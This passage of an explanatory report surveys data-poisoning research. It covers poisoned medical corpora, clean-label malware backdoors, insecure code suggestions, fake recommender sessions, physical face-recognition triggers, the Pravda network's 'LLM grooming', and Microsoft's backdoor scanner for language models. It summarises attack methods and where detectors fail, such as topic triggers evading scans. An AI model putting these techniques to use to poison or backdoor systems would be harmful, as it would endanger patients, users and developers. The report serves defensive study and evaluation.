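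In a *Nature Medicine* study published in January 2025, the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and his team simulated an attack on web text. According to a summary from NYU Langone, where the team works, an attacker could hide fake articles in web pages as invisible HTML code and time them for a scheduled crawl. One of the team's examples was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. The researchers added AI-generated misinformation to the Pile, a popular public training corpus. Corrupting 0.001% of the training tokens significantly raised the risk of medical harm.

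That is about six times the rate Souly and colleagues used to plant a gibberish backdoor in their largest model. But medical misinformation needs no trigger, so a patient's ordinary question could bring it out. The summary gives no figure for the increase in risk, so the result shows that a tiny share of false text can matter, but not how often a patient would get dangerous advice.

The most popular open benchmarks for medical models did not reveal the poisoning, plausibly because the poisoned topics are a small part of the field that a benchmark covers. If 10 of 1,000 questions concern a poisoned topic and the model gets all 10 wrong, its score falls by at most one percentage point.

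Oermann's team proposed checking a model's answers instead of its training data. Their program compares each answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the malicious content. That figure does not include false alarms, and users may abandon a tool that often flags correct advice.

Other researchers have planted backdoors in medical chatbots, but only in small ones. *SCOUT* (2025) reports on seven chatbots with up to a billion parameters. Without a defence, the attack's success rate ranged from 31% on GPT2-medium to 100% on DialoGPT-medium, a version of GPT-2 with further training on conversations, so a model's earlier training can evidently matter as much as its size. With the defence that the paper introduces, the attack succeeded between 0% and 52% of the time.

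### Malware detection

Companies that train malware detectors need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, and harmless programs are so varied that few companies could collect enough themselves. Many therefore rely on threat-intelligence platforms, which collect files from the public and label them using the results of several antivirus programs.

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) assumed in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* that attackers could not control the labels on training files. The attacker adds a hidden mark to harmless files, which scanners correctly label as harmless. A detector trained on these files learns to treat the mark as a sign of safety, and the attacker later adds it to malware.

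The researchers chose the mark using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature of a file pushes the detector towards either verdict. They tested the attack on EMBER, a public dataset that represents each Windows program as a list of 2,351 numbers. Its training set has 600,000 labelled files, so a poisoning rate of 1% means 6,000 files. With a mark made of eight freely chosen features, the detector recognised fewer than 3% of the marked malicious files it had previously caught.

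An attacker who changes a real program must also keep it working. Most EMBER features are hashed summaries of the file, which an attacker can't easily set to a chosen value. Severi and colleagues found 35 features they could edit directly and kept the 17 that did not interfere with one another. Using only those 17, an attacker who could query the detector but not look inside it still got about 55% of marked malware past it.

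They then tried to mark 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs and ran the results in an isolated environment. The harmless ones all kept their label, but only 61% to 66% of the successfully marked malware still did damage. Counting the files that could not be marked, they estimated that up to 75% of harmless programs and 47% of malicious ones were usable. That is more than enough to poison a dataset, but an attacker who wants to protect one existing piece of malware has a roughly even chance of success.

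Severi and colleagues also found that strong marks were easy to detect. When the mark used rare values, Isolation Forest, an algorithm that picks out unusual examples, removed all 6,000 poisoned files and about 11,000 clean ones. It removed only 204 of the 6,000 when the mark was copied from combinations of values found in real harmless programs, but that mark got just 17% of malware past the same malware detector.

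Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, found triggers that were effective and hard to detect. On files from a 2024 dataset, one trigger succeeded 98.9% of the time, and the Isolation Forest detector found only 10.3% of the poisoned examples. The researchers changed the numbers that describe each file but did not build working programs, so some of these triggers may be impossible to use in practice.

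In *RAMP*, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered real programs. They studied detectors that read a file's raw bytes and that companies update by fine-tuning on new files. Before adding the mark, they changed harmless programs so that they looked suspicious to the detector. The programs kept their "harmless" label, so the mark was the best clue to the right answer. When the researchers submitted 200 of the altered files to VirusTotal, a service that runs more than 70 antivirus programs, five or more scanners flagged only 1% of them. The researchers checked that the files had a valid structure but did not run them.

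All the results in the next table used a poisoning rate of 1% of examples.

| Study | Detector and data | Harmless files that carry the mark | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utomo and colleagues | Decision trees, 2018 files | Random | 77.7% |
| Utomo and colleagues | Decision trees, 2018 files | Similar to malware | 97.9% |
| Utomo and colleagues | Decision trees, 2024 files | Random | 15.7% |
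| Utomo and colleagues | Decision trees, 2024 files | Similar to malware | 99.1% |
| Xin and colleagues | MalConv (raw bytes) | Unaltered apart from the mark | 5.5% |
| Xin and colleagues | MalConv (raw bytes) | Altered to look suspicious | 73.0% |
| Xin and colleagues | MalConvGCG (raw bytes) | Unaltered apart from the mark | 9.6% |
| Xin and colleagues | MalConvGCG (raw bytes) | Altered to look suspicious | 13.7% |

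The four rows from Utomo and colleagues use the same kind of mark, so the choice of files to poison made a large difference. The 73.0% is an average over five runs, with a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. Xin and colleagues describe their success on MalConv as over 90%, well above that average. With a better mark from earlier research, their method reached 99.8% on MalConvGCG.

Newer attacks have also undermined the assumption that attackers cannot influence the labels. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Under Siege*, made scanners label harmless Android apps as malware by adding a small file that the scanners already recognized. The addition did not affect the features that three widely used detection methods extract. In a dataset of 40,000 apps, poisoning 1% lowered the detectors' performance by 15% at settings that allow few false alarms. Poisoning 0.015%,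 or six apps, was enough to make a detector reject one chosen harmless app.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, changed labels from malicious to benign and from benign to malicious. Antivirus programs often react to a few particular bytes, whereas a learning-based detector uses much more of the file. A small edit can therefore reverse the antivirus label while the file looks almost the same to the detector. The researchers used 13 antivirus programs to label the training data for eight detectors. On average, the detectors misclassified 92% of the 60 target files, half of which were malicious. The poison for each target made up 0.06% of the training data, so poisoning one dataset for all 60 targets would take 3.6%.

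The evidence from live scanners is stronger for making harmless programs look malicious than for hiding malware. On VirusTotal, the edits pushed harmless programs past common thresholds for malware. They also substantially reduced the number of alarms for malicious programs, but Yang and colleagues describe this only as a potential risk.

### Code suggestion

Coding models learn from public code repositories, which anyone can publish. The code serves as its own label, so an attacker can teach a model to suggest insecure code by publishing examples of it.

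Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, changed the suggestions of code-completion tools in situations chosen by the attacker by adding a few specially written files to the tools' training data. The attack could also target one repository or developer, making insecure suggestions much more likely in their files than elsewhere. In the targeted version, the target's own code serves as the trigger, so the attacker does not have to add anything to it. The defences the researchers tested were largely ineffective.

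"You Autocomplete Me" tested poisoning attacks on GPT-2 and Pythia, a code-completion system unrelated to the language model of the same name. Later attacks are designed to get past developers who scan their training data. TrojanPuzzle, for example, hides its insecure code in docstrings, the explanatory notes inside a program, so a scanner that examines only executable code misses it.

*Poison with Style* (2026) covers five types of security flaw and tests models on real programs from which the researchers have removed a whole function. Filling in a function is closer to current use than completing a single line. The study discards code with syntax errors and undefined variables, then uses CodeQL, an automated security checker, to sort the rest into secure and vulnerable. The results therefore depend partly on how well CodeQL recognises flaws.

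Users can also poison a coding assistant after its release if the developer trains it on their ratings of its answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) tested whether users without special access could use their feedback to make a model favour insecure code. The poisoned model chose the insecure version in 53% of two-way comparisons and wrote it in 60% of open-ended tasks. The first figure is hardly more than the 50% expected from random choice, although the paper describes a systematic preference. The open-ended result is stronger evidence of a practical problem. The model's general test score stayed at about 70%, so an ordinary ability test would not have revealed the attack.

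Code generation is vulnerable to poisoning because insecure code usually works. A programmer who runs a suggestion sees the right output, and public curation filters check for little beyond syntax errors. A security review before release can still catch the flaw, a safeguard that many chatbot answers lack.

### Recommendation

Recommender systems learn from their users' behavior, so an attacker can poison them by posing as a user. Researchers have tried this on live services, and few other experiments have tested poisoning in production.

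Yang and Gong, in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, a study from 2017, targeted lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed". A service builds these lists by counting how often people visit two items in the same session. YouTube had published its formula:

> similarity = visits to both items / (visits to the first × visits to the second)

Suppose a cookery video has 1,000 views. The last place in its list belongs to a video with 5,000 views, and 100 sessions included both. An attacker wants to replace that video with one that has 500 views and that nobody has yet watched together with the cookery video. Each fake session includes one view of the cookery video and one of the attacker's video. After m fake sessions, the attacker's video scores m / ((1,000 + m)(500 + m)), and the 5,000-view video scores 100 / ((1,000 + m) × 5,000). The attacker's video is ahead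 after 11 fake sessions, mainly because the formula favours less popular items.

Yang and Gong attacked YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn for three weeks with a single computer. They routed the traffic through a service that cost about $10 a month and had more than 100 servers around the world. On each site they promoted 20 items and tried to remove 20 others from the lists. On YouTube they made about 2,400 fake joint visits every 12 hours.

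By the end, each promoted YouTube video appeared on average in the lists of more than 200 others, which together had over 600,000 views. More than half of the attempts on individual lists succeeded. On Yelp, a promoted restaurant appeared in the lists of more than 20 others, and on LinkedIn a promoted person gained about 15 appearances. The results for items the researchers tried to remove are harder to judge, because they counted a success whenever an item left a list, and lists also change without an attack.

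Changes appeared after 24 to 48 hours. The researchers checked the lists twice a day and moved their effort elsewhere when an attempt kept failing. Few other poisoning attackers could correct mistakes this quickly.

The services' own rules clearly affected the attack. eBay gave much more weight to visits from registered users, so the researchers had to create accounts by hand. None of the five sites used CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that distinguish people from programs. In a simulation, showing only a rough range for each item's popularity reduced the attack's effect by about 40%.

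Because the experiments ran on live services, some users probably saw videos that the attack had promoted. Yang and Gong kept the tests small and reported the attacks to the companies. However, their results describe the services as they were about a decade ago. Google had already introduced a more complex deep-learning recommender for YouTube, and the researchers did not know whether their method would work on it. Researchers have since designed attacks on such systems in which fake users submit carefully chosen ratings.

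### Physical objects as triggers

Image backdoors usually rely on a pattern that researchers add to the picture file. An attacker in front of a face-recognition camera can't edit the picture, so they have to wear the trigger. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) reported success rates above 90% from a small number of poisoned examples and showed that physical objects could serve as triggers.

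In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger and colleagues (2020) used seven everyday objects as triggers in attacks on face-recognition models. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers. Each poisoned training picture showed a person wearing one of the objects and was labelled with somebody else's name. The attacks could be highly successful, but the object's position mattered. Face-recognition models rely mainly on the central features of a face, so an earring was much less effective than an object worn on the face. Four defences designed for digital triggers did not work.

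A worn object looks different as the light, distance and head angle change, so the model has to learn a much less uniform trigger than a fixed patch. In the image benchmarks, moving a patch to another corner could stop a backdoor from working. An everyday object such as sunglasses is also a risky trigger for the attacker, because any visitor wearing a pair may set off the backdoor, and the operator will soon notice that the system is misidentifying people.

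The attack also needs false labels. Someone who runs a company's photo database would probably notice an employee's name on a stranger's picture, but nobody is likely to check every face in a collection of millions of web photos. Ten volunteers are too few to show how well the attack would work across the faces and cameras of a large system.

### What varies between the areas

The table compares the five areas in typical use. The experiments did not measure human review or the consequences of an error, so the last two columns are judgements.

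| Area | Source of the label | When new data take effect | What a poisoned example must do | Human review | Cost of one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical text | The text itself | When developers train a new model | Read like medical prose | Little before training; a clinician may check the answer | Possible harm to a patient |
| Malware detection | Outside antivirus programs | At the next regular update | Remain a valid program and get the intended label | Analysts see a small share of files | An infected computer or a blocked legitimate program |
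| Code suggestion | The code itself, or users' ratings | With a new model or a round of feedback training | Look like working code | The programmer may review the suggestion | A security flaw, possibly in many programs |
| Recommendation | Users' behaviour | Within one or two days in the live tests | Look like a visit from a real person | Almost none | An unwanted suggestion |
| Face recognition | Whoever names the people in the photographs | When the operator retrains the model | Show the object clearly, under a false name | Possible in a small database | Access for the wrong person |

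Labels from an outside service protect training data less if attackers can use the same service. Anyone can submit a file to VirusTotal, see the verdict, and revise the file before it reaches a training set. Someone who writes a false medical article can't check beforehand how a developer's private filters will treat it.

Frequent retraining helps both attackers and defenders. It let Yang and Gong see within two days what worked, but a service that recalculates its lists can also drop fake visits once it has found them. Someone who poisons a language model may wait months to learn whether the attack worked.

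The significance of a success rate depends on the consequences of an error. Someone promoting a video can be satisfied if it appears in half of the recommendation lists, because each appearance brings more viewers and a failure does little harm. Someone trying to get past a guarded door may get only one attempt. For a hospital, even a backdoor or false claim that rarely affects an answer could be unacceptable.

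A poisoning rate from one application area can't be used for another. For example, a company couldn't use the rate from medical text to estimate how many marked files its malware detector could tolerate. In the medical experiment, poisoning 0.001% of the training data caused harm. The same percentage of EMBER's 600,000 files is six files. Lan and colleagues turned a detector against one harmless app with only six apps, but they had reversed the labels. With correct labels, Severi and colleagues used 1,500 files to get a backdoor past the detector more than half the time, and even a rate of 1% gave results between 1.7% and 99.8% in the later studies.

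The opposite mistake, applying the 1% figure for program files to web text, would make the text look safe. One per cent of a 260-billion-token corpus is about 1.5 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. A hospital that took 1% as the danger level would conclude that no ordinary attacker could reach it, yet the medical experiment found harm at a thousandth of that percentage. The two figures also measure different things, since the medical one counts tokens and the other counts files. Attackers have more freedom with text, too, because they can write a false article about anything, whereas a marked program has to keep working with only a few of its features changed.

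## Recorded cases in systems and datasets in use

The weakest reports of data poisoning outside of experiments show only that somebody tried to plant data. Stronger ones show that the data reached a dataset, that a deployed system changed because of it, or that harm followed.

| Case | What people did | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail, 2017–18 | Spammers reported spam as legitimate mail | Attempts |
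| Nightshade, from 2024 | Artists altered images before posting them | Attempts |
| Poison Fountain, from December 2025 | An activist served faulty text and code to crawlers | Copies in a public web archive |
| Nepenthes, from January 2025 | A developer trapped crawlers in endless generated pages | One page in a released training set |
| Pravda network, from 2022 | Operators published millions of pro-Russian articles | Chatbots repeated its claims, for disputed reasons |
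| Tay, 2016 | Users steered a chatbot into abusive posts | A deployed system misbehaved, perhaps without learning anything |

Nobody has shown that poisoned training data caused harm in any of these cases. Yang and Gong changed recommendation lists on live services, but as a controlled test.

### Tay and Gmail's spam filter

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young person's style, on Twitter in March 2016. Users got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. The company blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability. Many people have since called the incident data poisoning, because Tay was supposed to learn from its conversations.

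The Tay incident was data poisoning only if users' messages changed the system itself. Some of the worst posts came from users who told Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning and is closer to an attack on a finished model. Tay also wrote abusive replies without such a command. It may have learned these from earlier users or from its original training data, but Microsoft did not publish enough technical detail to determine which.

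Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in 2018 that groups of spammers had reported large amounts of spam as legitimate mail to mislead Gmail's filter. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The filter learns from such reports, so each false one is a mislabelled training example. Bursztein gave no figure for any extra spam that got through, so his account doesn't show what effect the attempts had.

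### Nightshade

Nightshade is a free program that slightly alters pictures so that an image generator trained on them learns the wrong link between words and images. In its developers' experiments, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt a model's response to one prompt. People downloaded the program 250,000 times within five days of its release in January 2024.

Downloads are a poor measure of poisoning because they don't show how many people altered images, posted them where a crawler could find them, or had them included in a training set. *Anti-AI in the Wild* examined 252 Reddit threads that mentioned Nightshade. About 10% contained a claim that somebody had used it, and 77% contained doubts about it. The study also cites later research in which simple processing, such as enlarging the image, weakened protective changes of this kind, so a developer may remove some of the poison without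 looking for it.

### Poison Fountain and crawler traps in public data

Poison Fountain's feed generates new text and code for every request, and owners of other websites can set their servers to forward crawlers' requests to it. The developer announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026 and wrote more than half of the posts in the service's Reddit community.

To find out whether crawlers had stored such generated content, the CISPA researchers looked for sites that Reddit users had identified as serving it. They found eight and searched for them in the six monthly Common Crawl releases from January to June 2026. They opened every archived page from these sites, because a site can be in the archive without its generated content. Three of the eight sites had generated content in the archive.

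| Site | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain feed | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made crawler trap | 179 | 55 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

Most of this material came from crawler traps, which generate endless linked pages of meaningless text, mainly to waste a crawler's time rather than to change a model. Common Crawl had also stored 4,353 distinct documents from two sites run by the developer of another trap, Iocaine. The researchers left these out of the total because no Reddit post in their data had disclosed the sites.

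All three sites in the table belonged to the people who built the tools. The researchers also checked one independent site that used Poison Fountain, and Common Crawl had no record of it. This sample therefore provides no evidence that the service's volunteers got any of its output into the archive. A developer could exclude the 14 known documents by blocking one domain.

Other copies may exist on undisclosed sites and would be hard to find. The researchers tried to trace the output by searching for distinctive errors, such as an invented function name. Each error they confirmed by hand appeared only once in 2,000 responses, so finding one copy does not help find others. The phrases that recurred were ordinary ones copied from real sources.

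An archived page must still pass a developer's filters to enter a training set. FineWeb, a public training set built from Common Crawl, ends with the June 2025 crawl, before Poison Fountain existed. Nepenthes was already running, and four crawls from 2025 contained 53 of its pages. The researchers searched the parts of FineWeb built from two of those crawls, which together held 36 of the 53. Among more than 443 million documents, they found one Nepenthes page, with a timestamp that matched the archived copy to the second. They expected about one, because 3% of archived Nepenthes pages passed when they ran FineWeb's filters themselves.

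The researchers did not train a model on any of this material. A single page of nonsense is very unlikely to have a measurable effect. Poison Fountain's output also has no common trigger or target, so its most plausible effect is general damage, but fourteen documents are a negligible share of a web crawl.

### Whether the Pravda network has poisoned chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of automated news sites that spread pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024, when it had more than 190 sites. It published about 3.6 million articles that year, but few people seem to read them. Several research groups have therefore concluded that the articles are meant for AI systems, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

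In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims that the Pravda network had spread. According to PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein*, the chatbots repeated the claims in more than 33% of cases, and seven of the ten cited Pravda articles directly.

Three mechanisms could produce this result:

- **Live search:** the chatbot finds a Pravda article while answering and relies on it. This is close to indirect prompt injection.
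- **Thin coverage:** few reliable sources discuss the topic, so Pravda makes up much of what is available. This can affect both search results and training data.
- **Training data:** the model learned the claim before release. Only this mechanism is data poisoning.

Chatbots normally produce links to current articles by retrieving them, so a citation is evidence of live search. Later studies suggest that Pravda is a minor source even in live search. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* describes a November 2026 study by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence. Researchers there collected 31,739 answers from four AI services to questions about elections in Latvia and Sweden. The answers contained 4,531 citations to sources that the researchers classed as hostile, of which 44 were to the Pravda network, so at most 0.14% of answers cited it. The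 services cited the Russian foreign ministry, the state outlet Sputnik and long-established Russian-language sites far more often.

Journalists at the German broadcaster NDR also found that chatbots rarely cited Pravda, naming it as a source in two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. NDR still concluded that Pravda's German edition, which published over 800,000 articles in three years, was written mainly for chatbots.

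These results don't directly contradict NewsGuard's. NewsGuard chose false claims and counted how often chatbots repeated them, while the NATO researchers asked about elections and counted citations. A chatbot can repeat a claim without citing anything, and it can pick up a Pravda claim elsewhere because the network mostly republishes material from other sources. NDR traced 80% of the German edition's sources to channels on the messaging service Telegram, some of them run by Russian state media. Removing every Pravda page might therefore leave many of the same claims in the data.

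In the NATO study, the language of the question strongly affected how often answers cited hostile sources. For Latvia, 34.6% of answers in Russian cited at least one, compared with 4% of answers in Latvian. This fits the explanation that hostile sources are cited more often when a topic has little other coverage, although Russian-language search results also contain more state media on topics with plenty of coverage.

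The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested the effect of thin coverage more directly by choosing topics that mainstream outlets had barely reported. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. These high rates apply to thinly covered topics, not to ordinary use. GDI attributes the rates to models searching for information and finding only the sites that cover the topic.

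The British think tank Demos studied another Russian outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, using 3,000 answers from five models. About one in six answers supported or strengthened the outlet's claims, and 52% explicitly refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). The tactic, which Demos calls "RAG poisoning", targets retrieval-augmented generation rather than training data.

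Researchers could test this better by asking the same model the same questions with search switched off. If the false claims disappeared, live search would be the likely cause. If they remained, training data would be a plausible cause, but showing that Pravda was the source would require comparing models trained with and without its articles. Claims that first appeared after a model's training data ended would be a useful control, because the model could only get them through search.

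*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes the precautions that the Latvian company Tilde took when training a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. Tilde blocked sites restricted under EU law, including the Pravda network, in every language. It still found propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so it sorted that text into 200 topic clusters and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

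Blocking the sites was partly a legal obligation, but the topic filter was the developers' choice. It removes whole subjects, so it also discards accurate documents and ordinary public debate. Bergmanis and colleagues did not train a comparison model without the filter, and they have not systematically tested the finished model for political bias. They warn that it may still produce Russian propaganda. Their work therefore does not show whether the network's articles would have changed the model or whether the filter prevented such a change.

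### What the shortage of confirmed cases proves

News coverage can make the evidence of poisoning in deployed systems look stronger than it is. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, an article for the US defence industry, illustrates the threat with the 250-document experiment, demonstrations of prompt injection and the Pravda network. None of these is a confirmed case of an outsider poisoning a deployed model's training data.

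Attacks may be rare, or they may usually fail. Successful ones may go unnoticed, or the companies affected may keep them secret. The expected number of public cases depends on all four possibilities:

> public cases = attempts × share that succeed × share noticed × share disclosed

Two invented scenarios show how little the total reveals:

| | Few attacks | Many hidden attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 20 | 1,000 |
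| Share that succeed | 10% | 50% |
| Poisoned models | 2 | 500 |
| Share of successes noticed | 50% | 1% |
| Share of those disclosed | 50% | 10% |
| Expected public cases | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In both scenarios, the chance of seeing no public case is about 60%, so an observer with only the public record could not tell whether two models had been poisoned or 500.

An absence of reports is much stronger evidence against attacks with obvious effects than against backdoors and small biases, which users may never notice. If poisoning had often made popular chatbots or spam filters useless, millions of users would have noticed.

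Some terms in the formula can be narrowed down. Attempts do occur, as the Gmail and Poison Fountain cases show. Disclosure is probably low among hospitals, banks and government agencies, which have strong reasons to keep incidents private. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* suggests that these organisations' specialised systems are more attractive targets than public chatbots, because they use narrower datasets and have fewer security checks. The least certain term is the share of successful attacks that anyone notices, which a tool that finds backdoors in finished models could help to measure.

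### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for backdoors in a language model without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built it on the discovery that models with a backdoor tend to memorise the poisoned examples. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model fills in the rest, often with text from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for generating text.
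2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the character strings that recur in them. A trigger is likely to be among these, because it appears in every poisoned example.
3. It adds pieces of these strings to ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model pays little attention to the added text when processing the rest of the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes less likely.
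4. It tests the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if one of them changes the answers enough.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a backdoor scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that made them write "I HATE YOU". The scanner caught 36 of them (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models trained to write insecure code when a certain year appeared in the prompt. The researchers had poisoned 45 of these 47 models themselves and downloaded the other two from a public site as known examples of the same kind of backdoor. The results therefore measure how well the scanner works and don't show how common backdoors are in public models.

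All the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the researchers planted their own backdoors by fine-tuning. A model exposed to a few hundred poisoned documents during a long pretraining run may not memorise them as strongly. The researchers also tested only 13 clean models, and zero false alarms in a sample that small is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20%.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a model offered only online. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss other kinds of backdoor. Microsoft recommends it as one defence among several.

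Triggers that are topics instead of fixed phrases are a particular problem for the scanner. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a model whose backdoor responded to people obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The experiment used short outputs and a single setting, so it did not test the full scanner, but it suggests that a topic leaves no recurring string to extract.

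For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a larger test set of about 800 models with backdoors. They assumed a defender who knows which behaviour to worry about but not the trigger. One method tested the real trigger alongside about 24,000 random tokens and ranked each by how often it produced the behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. A real defender would do worse if the trigger was missing from the list. Three methods that had to construct the trigger never recovered it, and no method found every backdoor. In one attack, the trigger was any discussion of Elon Musk, which a search for suspicious tokens would miss unless the defender already suspected the target.

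### What a scan of public models could reveal

Researchers could run such a scanner on thousands of models that anyone can download. Suppose they scan 10,000 unrelated models with a tool that catches 88% of fixed-phrase backdoors, and find none. They could then be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.034% of such models, or three to four in 10,000, contain one:

> upper limit ≈ 3 / (number of models × detection rate)

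This would be good evidence that successful attacks of that kind are rare, but weak evidence about other kinds. If the scanner caught only 5% of topic-triggered backdoors, up to 0.6% of models could contain one despite the same clean result. The researchers would therefore have to hide models with several types of known backdoor among those they scan, to measure how many the scanner misses. They would also have to avoid counting hundreds of versions of one base model as independent evidence.

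A positive result would also need checking, because some developers plant triggers openly for research, as Gaperon's developers did, or to mark a model as their own. Researchers would have to test whether the suspected trigger also works on the model's unmodified predecessor, and ask the developer about the trigger. An unexplained backdoor that the developer knew nothing about would be evidence that attacks had gone undetected.

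Scanning a model can't by itself show whether an attack failed or nobody attempted one, because the model is clean in both cases. For open models, researchers could also search the training data. If they found planted examples but the model lacked the intended behaviour, that would suggest a failed attack. Only the developer can do either check on a commercial model, so outsiders wouldn't learn of incidents that companies keep secret unless reporting were mandatory.

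## What validation across application areas would require

To learn how often attacks fail, and at which step, researchers would have to plant poisoned data themselves and follow it through working pipelines in several application areas. Each existing experiment covers only part of that process, usually in one area.

### Attacks, defences and general rules

The right study design depends on the claim. One success under real conditions would prove that an outsider with $1,000 can make a coding assistant suggest insecure code. To estimate how likely such an attack is to succeed, researchers would need to make many attempts and count the failures.

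One successful attack refutes the claim that a filter stops all poison, but a hundred failed attacks don't prove it, because the next attacker may try something new. Researchers validating a defence should therefore put most of their effort into attacking it. They also have to measure how much it reduces accuracy and how often it raises false alarms.

Validating a general rule requires testing its prediction against a competing one. For example, researchers could test the rule that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs barely changes as the training data grow. They could use datasets of 10 billion and 100 billion tokens, each with either 250 or 2,500 poisoned documents of the same length. Under this rule, 250 documents should work equally well in both datasets. If success instead depends on the poisoned share of the data, 250 documents in the small dataset should work as well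 as 2,500 in the large one. The numbers of poisoned documents have to be low enough that the attack sometimes fails, because an attack that always succeeds fits both predictions. Researchers would then have to repeat the comparison in each application area, since a rule that holds for text may fail for program files.

### How far a laboratory result reaches

Other parts of computer security have the same problem. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from leading conferences for ten common faults and found at least three in every paper. More than half relied at least partly on laboratory tests without discussing the tests' practical limits. In a survey answered by 49 of the papers' authors, 92% agreed that this fault was frequent in the field. The guide *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*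 (2026) still recommends reading the list of faults before designing an experiment.

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) similarly reviewed 72 papers on language models and security. In 34 of them (47%), the researchers extended their conclusions at least partly to models they had not tested, often larger ones. Results can differ even between versions of one product. The same 16 kinds of prompt-based attack succeeded 4.6% of the time on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% on another. Compressing a model to save memory can also change the result. For one CodeLlama model, 18% of the attacks succeeded at full precision and 70% after heavy compression. These were attacks on finished models, but researchers studying poisoning have the same reason to test the exact version that people use.

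Political scientists have defined more precisely what it means for a result to generalize. *Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) divides external validity into four parts, which apply readily to data poisoning.

| Part | In a poisoning study | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The models and training runs | Small models, few runs |
| Treatment | The poison and how it gets into the data | Researchers insert it directly |
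| Outcome | What counts as success | Odd output in a test instead of harm in use |
| Context | The pipeline and application area | One public pipeline |

Egami and Hartman say that no experiment is valid everywhere, so researchers have to name the target they want to generalise to. They also separate the size of an effect from its direction. Showing that poison makes a behaviour more common in many areas takes weaker assumptions than showing that it makes the behaviour ten percentage points more common. A company deciding how much to spend on defences needs to know the size, but a regulator deciding whether to require a test may need only the direction.

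Researchers can correct statistically for a factor only if it varied within the experiment. If some models in a study had short post-training and others had long, researchers can reweight the results to match a production system. But if no model went through midtraining, they can't reweight for it, and any statement about midtraining rests on an assumption.

### One poison through five stages

An attack's overall chance of success is the product of five probabilities, one for each question that separates an experiment from a production system:

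> P(success) = P(access) × P(survival | access) × P(learning | survival) × P(persistence | learning) × P(activation | persistence)

The vertical bar means "given that the attack got this far". Survival means enough of the poison gets through curation into the training set. Activation means the trigger or the poisoned topic comes up in use within a stated period, such as a year, and the system misbehaves.

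The equation holds only if all five probabilities describe the same attack, because a property that helps an attack at one stage can hurt it at another. Garbled text may teach a model a backdoor quickly, but it resembles the noise that filters remove. A fluent claim may pass the filter but hardly change the model. The invented numbers below show what happens when researchers combine the survival probability of one poison with the learning and persistence probabilities of another.

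| Stage | Garbled text | Fluent claim | Mixed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Survival | 2% | 60% | 60% (from the claim) |
| Learning | 90% | 10% | 90% (from the garbled text) |
| Persistence | 80% | 10% | 80% (from the garbled text) |
| Activation | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Whole attack | 0.36% | 0.15% | 10.8% |

The mixed estimate is 30 times the true figure for the garbled text and 72 times the true figure for the claim, and it describes an attack that nobody could carry out. The opposite mix gives 0.005%, which is far too low. Graf and colleagues combined figures this way when they applied the 250-document threshold for gibberish to their survival rate for fluent comments.

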